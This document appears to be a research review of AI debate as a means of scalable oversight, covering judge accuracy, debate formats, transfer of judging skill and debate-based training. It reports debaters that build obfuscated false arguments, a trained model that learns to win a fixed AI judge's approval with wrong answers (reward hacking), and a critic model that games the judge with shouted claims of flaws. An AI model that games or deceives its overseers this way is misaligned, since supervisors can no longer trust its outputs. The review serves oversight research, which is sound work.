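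Tests with AI judges give little support for adding rounds to debates. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that accuracy was highest after one or two. A strong judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed accurate as the debates grew longer, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that an AI judge was equally accurate with one round and with two. In consultancy, however, Khan and colleagues' AI judges became more accurate with more rounds, perhaps because questions gradually made them less likely to believe the consultant.

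### The right to ask questions

A judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever the judge is unsure about. In the informal debate that Irving and Askell describe, a layperson misunderstood the question, and one exchange might have cleared up the mistake.

Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions after trying pilot debates without them. In those pilots, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. They couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, and sometimes repeated themselves. Nobody addressed the judges' basic confusions. The debates also often ended too early because the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the case was to someone who hadn't. These were the impressions of a small team, which did not compare accuracy with and without questions.

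Khan and colleagues compared static debates with interactive ones, in which the judge could comment or ask questions after the first and second rounds. Each judge took part in both formats, and the researchers varied which questions were debated in each. Accuracy was the same in both, which surprised the researchers. With roughly 240 verdicts in each format, the margin of error for the difference is about six percentage points either way. Letting judges comment or ask questions might therefore have a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

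One possible reason is that debaters had the same word limit in both formats, so answering the judge left them less space for new evidence. Another is that the honest debater's main failing was a poor choice of quotations, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't know which quotation is missing. In 5% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had also not addressed the judge's question, even though judges could ask questions in only about half of the debates.

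In the static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge read the exchange afterward. The researchers found no significant difference between these and the interactive consultancies. This suggests that a model can ask the questions about as well as a person can, but it doesn't show whether consultancy needs questions at all.

Static debates also save time. In Khan and colleagues' interactive sessions, judges typically had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

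### Longer arguments

Researchers have tested making both sides' arguments longer, which gives the judge more information, and making only one side's longer, which may give that side an unfair advantage.

In one of Khan and colleagues' smaller experiments, debaters wrote either 80 to 110 words per argument or 300 to 350. The judges gave 578 verdicts, some of them in consultancies, on 32 questions. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, the same range as in their other experiments with GPT-4 debaters. Tripling the length thus changed accuracy by at most six points, which is too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. In the survey, nine of the 16 judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference.

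For the main experiment, the researchers capped debaters' arguments at 150 words, largely because AI judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse. Consultants' arguments could be up to 300 words. Michael and colleagues set a limit of 750 characters per turn after pilots in which debaters did not always fill longer turns and struggled to make a coherent case in shorter ones.

There is some evidence that people favor whichever side writes more. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, the share of judges who chose an answer, compared with judges who saw only the story, rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten additional words in its argument (p = 0.001) and by 4.2 points for every additional snippet. The writers decided how much to write, so longer arguments may also have been better ones. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so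 this preference would not have favored either.

Liu and colleagues made one side long-winded in some debates and estimated that verdicts shifted toward that side by 11.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). This was the largest of their four estimates, but it was not statistically significant. The long-winded side also gave a second reason for its accusation, supported by additional facts from the story, while the other side gave only one. A judge could sensibly find two reasons more convincing than one, so even a clear result would not have shown that length alone sways people. To test that, the researchers would have to make one side repeat itself without adding evidence.

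Until someone does, equal word limits are a simple precaution. Debaters may still not present the same amount of evidence, so organizers may want to limit the number of quotations as well.

### Minimum reading times

A maximum time can stop judges from reading the source text, and a minimum time is meant to make them read the transcript. Liu and colleagues enforced their minimum with a countdown for each turn, based on a reading speed of 600 words per minute. The countdowns added up to 61 seconds for the shortest debate and 83 seconds for the longest, which implies lengths of about 610 and 830 words.

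This is much faster than most people read. The researchers cite a typical range of 200 to 400 words per minute for silent reading, and they set the limit for their later check at 400. On the shortest debate, a judge who finished in 70 seconds would have passed the countdown but failed the later check, which required about 92 seconds. Of the 31 people they excluded, 29 had read too fast and two had failed the question about the story.

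The two controls work well together. A countdown set at a normal reading speed would delay and annoy fast readers, while one set at 600 words per minute lets some skimming through. The later check catches the skimmers, though it may also remove a few genuinely fast readers. Neither control catches a judge who opens a turn and looks at something else until the countdown ends. The question about the story was too easy to catch many such judges, because it only covered the central event, such as the disappearance of a necklace. The wrong options were a canceled meeting, a returned item and a written confession.

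No published debate study appears to have randomly assigned some judges to a minimum reading time and others to none. A countdown might make judges read more carefully, or they might just wait for it to end.

### Comparisons within and between studies

Outside of pilot studies, researchers have tested three of these conditions with human judges by varying each one within the same experiment, keeping the judges and the type of question the same. Khan and colleagues varied whether judges could ask questions and how long the arguments were, and Parrish and colleagues added a round of counterarguments. None of these changes clearly improved accuracy. The evidence on argument length comes from one fairly small experiment, and the judges who read the counterarguments could also consult the story.

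Access to the story is the condition most likely to explain why the early and later studies disagree, but its effect is hard to isolate. In the pilot for their second study, Parrish and colleagues had the same judges answer first without the story and then with it, so the judges had already thought about the question by the time they saw the story. The pilot for their first study compared different lengths of access but had no group without access. Judges in the later studies also read longer debates by different debaters, and had much more time and better pay per verdict. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between about 71% and 88%.

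An experimenter could use the arguments that Parrish and colleagues published to test the effect of access to the story. One group of judges would read only the snippets, and another would read the snippets and arguments. Neither group would see the story or have a time limit. If the arguments helped these judges, the story had probably made them unnecessary in the original study. If they still didn't help, the arguments themselves were more likely the problem. The pilot for the second study included both tasks before judges saw the story, but its main purpose was to choose judges and set the time limit. At the original rates of pay, 4,400 verdicts from each group would cost about $3,800 before fees, though judges with no time limit would need higher pay per question to cover the extra reading time.

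## Whether judging skill carries over to new subjects and stronger debaters

Organizers want judges for questions they can't answer themselves, but they can score judges only on questions with known answers. The subjects will also differ, since most tests use short stories and the real questions might be about chemistry or software. The debaters will probably be more capable than in the tests, because people need debate most when an AI system knows more or reasons better than they do.

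A new subject or stronger debaters could lower judges' average accuracy, and a supervisor who relied on the old figure would then trust their verdicts too much. Either change could also alter which judges are best, and screening them on stories is useful only if their ranking stays roughly the same.

### Scoring the same judges twice

To find out whether judges keep the same ranking when the subject or the debaters change, experimenters would have to score each judge once under each condition and correlate the scores. To test a change of subject, the same people could judge debates about stories and then debates about chemistry. To test a change of debaters, they could judge only debates about stories, with a weaker model arguing a random half of the questions and a stronger model arguing the rest.

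Luck would make judges' scores in two subjects less correlated than their underlying skill. With 50 debates per subject, luck would add about as much variation to the scores as differences in skill do in Michael and colleagues' model, so only about half of the variation would reflect skill. The scores would then have a correlation of about 0.5 even if skill carried over perfectly, and about 0.25 if the correlation between skill in the two subjects was 0.5.

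A low correlation could therefore mean that skill doesn't carry over, or just that the tests were short. A third set of 50 debates, about stories again, would help separate the two. If judges' first story scores predict their chemistry scores as well as they predict their second story scores, the skill carries over. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.25 takes about 120 judges. If each judged all 150 debates, they would give 18,000 verdicts, which would cost nearly $100,000 at $5.40 each.

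### From one subject to another

No published study appears to have followed the same human judges across subjects in this way. The New York University code pilots hired people who had already judged debates about stories, but each took part in only two debates per pilot. In the first experiment of *Confirmation bias*, people answered one question in each of four fields, too few to measure anyone's skill in a field. Michael and colleagues call it an open problem whether human judgment stays accurate and well calibrated in new domains.

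Carro and colleagues tested whether what a judge learns from a debate carries over to a related question. Their debaters had to argue in line with a general belief about the topic, so a debate about one detail also conveyed a view of the whole topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, a judge would say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

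Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the related question afterward. The second figure was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The related questions may also have been easier than the first ones. A group that answered them without reading a debate would have shown any difference in difficulty.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because final accuracy was almost the same as the 57.6% among judges who answered again about the statements they had seen debated. But the margin of error on that comparison was about 14 points either way, so a large part of the benefit could have disappeared.

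Even a clear result would have shown only that a belief carried over, not that judging skill did. The related question came with no debate, so there were no new arguments to judge. Someone who has learned that supersonic airliners existed can guess that the aircraft in the accident was one, even if they judge arguments badly. A gullible judge who believed the wrong debater would carry over a false belief in the same way. To measure skill, the researchers would have had to give each person many debates on each of two topics, but each person judged only one debate.

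### Weaker and stronger debaters

There is more evidence about changes in the debaters. Khan and colleagues used AI judges to rate their AI debaters with Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. GPT-4-Turbo, which argued in the main human experiment, was rated 141. People also judged debates in which a weaker model, either Claude 2.1 (rated 79) or GPT-3.5-Turbo (−60), argued against a copy of itself. By these ratings, GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 2.1 59% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 76% of the time.

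Human judges were less accurate with these two models than with GPT-4, and the models were less persuasive as consultants. Michael and colleagues' judges likewise did somewhat better with human debaters than with GPT-4, and somewhat worse with human consultants.

A likely reason is that skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. When Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive, defending the correct answer gave them a larger advantage. This is encouraging, but all these models had been trained in ways that favor honesty, and the two experiments with people used different questions. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed effective dishonest strategies.

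The ratings also poorly predicted how people would respond. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced very similar results with human judges, although their ratings were more than twice as far apart as those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them. Organizers therefore can't rely on AI judges to predict how much harder a new debater will be for people to judge.

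#### Do the same judges stay on top?

These comparisons concern average accuracy. Khan and colleagues do not report whether the judges who did best with GPT-4-Turbo also did best with the weaker models. They collected 519 verdicts with the weaker models, only about 25 for each of 21 judges, so luck would have obscured any such pattern.

Michael and colleagues' statistical model allows a rough estimate, because it separates a judge's general skill (variance 0.2) from an independent extra skill in each setting other than human debate. If the extra skill has variance v, the correlation between a judge's skill in human debate and in the other setting is

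√(0.2 / (0.2 + v)).

| Setting | Extra variance | Implied correlation with skill in human debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| AI debate | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| AI consultancy | 2.8 | 0.26 |

Based on these figures, a good record in human debates somewhat predicts how well a judge will do when AI systems debate, but it predicts little about how well they will question an AI consultant. Skill varies most in AI consultancy, and organizers would have to test people on consultancy itself to select judges for it.

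The estimates are very rough, and the model could not have produced a negative correlation because it assumes that general skill helps in every setting. GPT-4 also argued less well than the human debaters, so these figures apply to judges moving to weaker debaters.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Some dishonest arguments may defeat even an excellent judge. In their 2020 experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

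Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen for being extremely hard to factor. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and gives a test that proves it. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them.

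They were more worried about the counterintuitive physics puzzles, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they studied. The debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if the false answer were correct, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater asserts the claim, says that it supports the false answer, and does the same with further claims. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support the false answer.

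An honest debater who can't find the mistake in a long argument can say only that there is one somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and there is time to check ten at random. The check finds the false step 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps, exactly as with a sound argument. Selecting or training judges can't help them tell these cases apart, because nothing in the transcript distinguishes them. The judge could infer something from the honest debater's failure to find a mistake only if the judge knew that this debater would have found one if it existed.

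Michael and colleagues reply that judges can report uncertainty. A well-calibrated judge who can't settle a debate will stay near 50%, and the supervisor will know not to rely on the verdict. This prevents confident mistakes but leaves the question unanswered, and the judge will also reject some long arguments that are sound. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments about physics, in which the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

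Calibration may therefore matter more than accuracy when organizers choose judges for such questions. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when their credences were above 90%, although obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in those debates, where debaters could quote the story and judges could ask questions. A screening test could include deliberately obfuscated debates to see whose credences stay near 50%.

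Other researchers have tried to change the rules of debate instead. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a protocol in which an honest debater can win without much more computation than the opponent. Their proof relies on stability assumptions. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments for problems that break down into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. In theoretical work, Irving (2025) and Voudouris and colleagues (2026) consider the related danger that dishonest debaters could exploit systematic errors in human judgment.

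### AI judges as a test of the threshold model

If debate works only with judges above some level of ability, accuracy should change with the judge's ability. Recruiting people across a wide range of ability is hard, but researchers can have AI models of very different strength judge the same transcripts.

When Khan and colleagues tested models as judges on 400 questions about stories, stronger models were more accurate, and every judge did better with debate than with consultancy. The benefit of debate grew with the judge's ability. It seems to have grown gradually rather than at a sharp threshold, although they tested only a few models, all from 2023.

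The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study give a less orderly picture. They read the same kind of debates about science and technology as the human judges:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
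| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the human judges and GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, became significantly worse, and two other small models also lost accuracy. The threshold model predicts this kind of harm for weak judges. But the table doesn't show that people are above the threshold and most of these models below it, because the larger models probably knew many of the facts from training and so had few mistakes to correct, and they still finished well ahead of the human judges.

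Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50% and left more room for improvement. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50% to 60%, while the other three large models changed by less than two points. A model that sticks to a false belief in this test may be following its instructions rather than judging badly.

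Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined how judges that benefit from debate differ from those that don't. In their version of debate, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether the solution was correct, and a weaker model acted as judge. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

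The judge's ability to solve the problems alone did not predict which pairings would benefit. In the pairings that did, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. When these judges reached a correct verdict after hearing a critic, they had done their own checking at least 91% of the time. In the other two pairings, the figure was between 16% and 53%, and the judges checked less than they did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated criticism as testimony to summarize.

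The successful pairings were also the most capable overall, and five pairings are too few to isolate the cause. Still, the result suggests that an organizer who rates human judges' written explanations for quality, as Khan and colleagues did, could also record whether each explanation shows the judge testing a claim.

Training can also enable a judge to benefit from debate when it did not before. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 post, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 judged debates between copies of GPT-4o about exam questions from many fields. The baseline, a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on 500 questions without debates, scored 69.2%. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did not beat this baseline, but GPT-3.5 reached 73.2% after training on debates about the same 500 questions.

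The trained judge was less accurate when weaker models debated. A reader of the post pointed out that it had trained only on GPT-4o's debates, so it may have done worse because the new debates were unfamiliar. Training on debaters of mixed ability did not solve this, because judges trained that way gained nothing from debate. According to the post, they may have learned to ignore the arguments. Human judges who practice with only one debater could have the same difficulty with unfamiliar ones.

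### Why debate training uses AI judges

Debate was meant to supply a training signal, and in 2026 researchers used it to train large models, with AI judges in place of people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe one of these projects, at Google DeepMind, in the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They explain that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. People can't read that quickly enough to reward each attempt, and programs can't score attempts when the goal is good writing or sound research.

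Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticized it. A weaker judge, kept fixed during training, decided whether Alice was right, and Alice's reward was the share of eight votes in her favor. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

The experiment directly tests the second gap, because the same judge faced steadily stronger debaters. When the judge saw only Alice's solution, she learned to win its approval with wrong answers, which is called reward hacking, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the judge also saw Bob's criticism, its performance held up much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

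An even weaker judge fell to reward hacking sooner, but adding a round in which Alice answered the criticism made up for this. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends partly on the rules of the debate. The rules also had to restrain Bob, who won almost every debate in early runs without a word limit, and accuracy collapsed. Even with a limit of up to 150 words, he wrote words in all capitals and declared that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

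Brown-Cohen and Kenton assign people to design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Michael and colleagues would also use human verdicts to train the AI judge, and would keep collecting them as the subjects change and the debaters improve. They suggest that this training may also discourage the judge from answering from memory instead of relying on the debate.

Human verdicts are most useful on questions without an answer key, since researchers can check the AI judge directly where a key exists, as with mathematics problems. On other questions, auditors could have people judge a sample of the debates the AI judged and look for disagreements. A disagreement would show that a debate needs a closer look, but not whether the person or the AI judge was wrong. To decide how much weight to give the person's verdict, auditors would need evidence of how well that person judges debates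 on similar subjects between similarly strong debaters.
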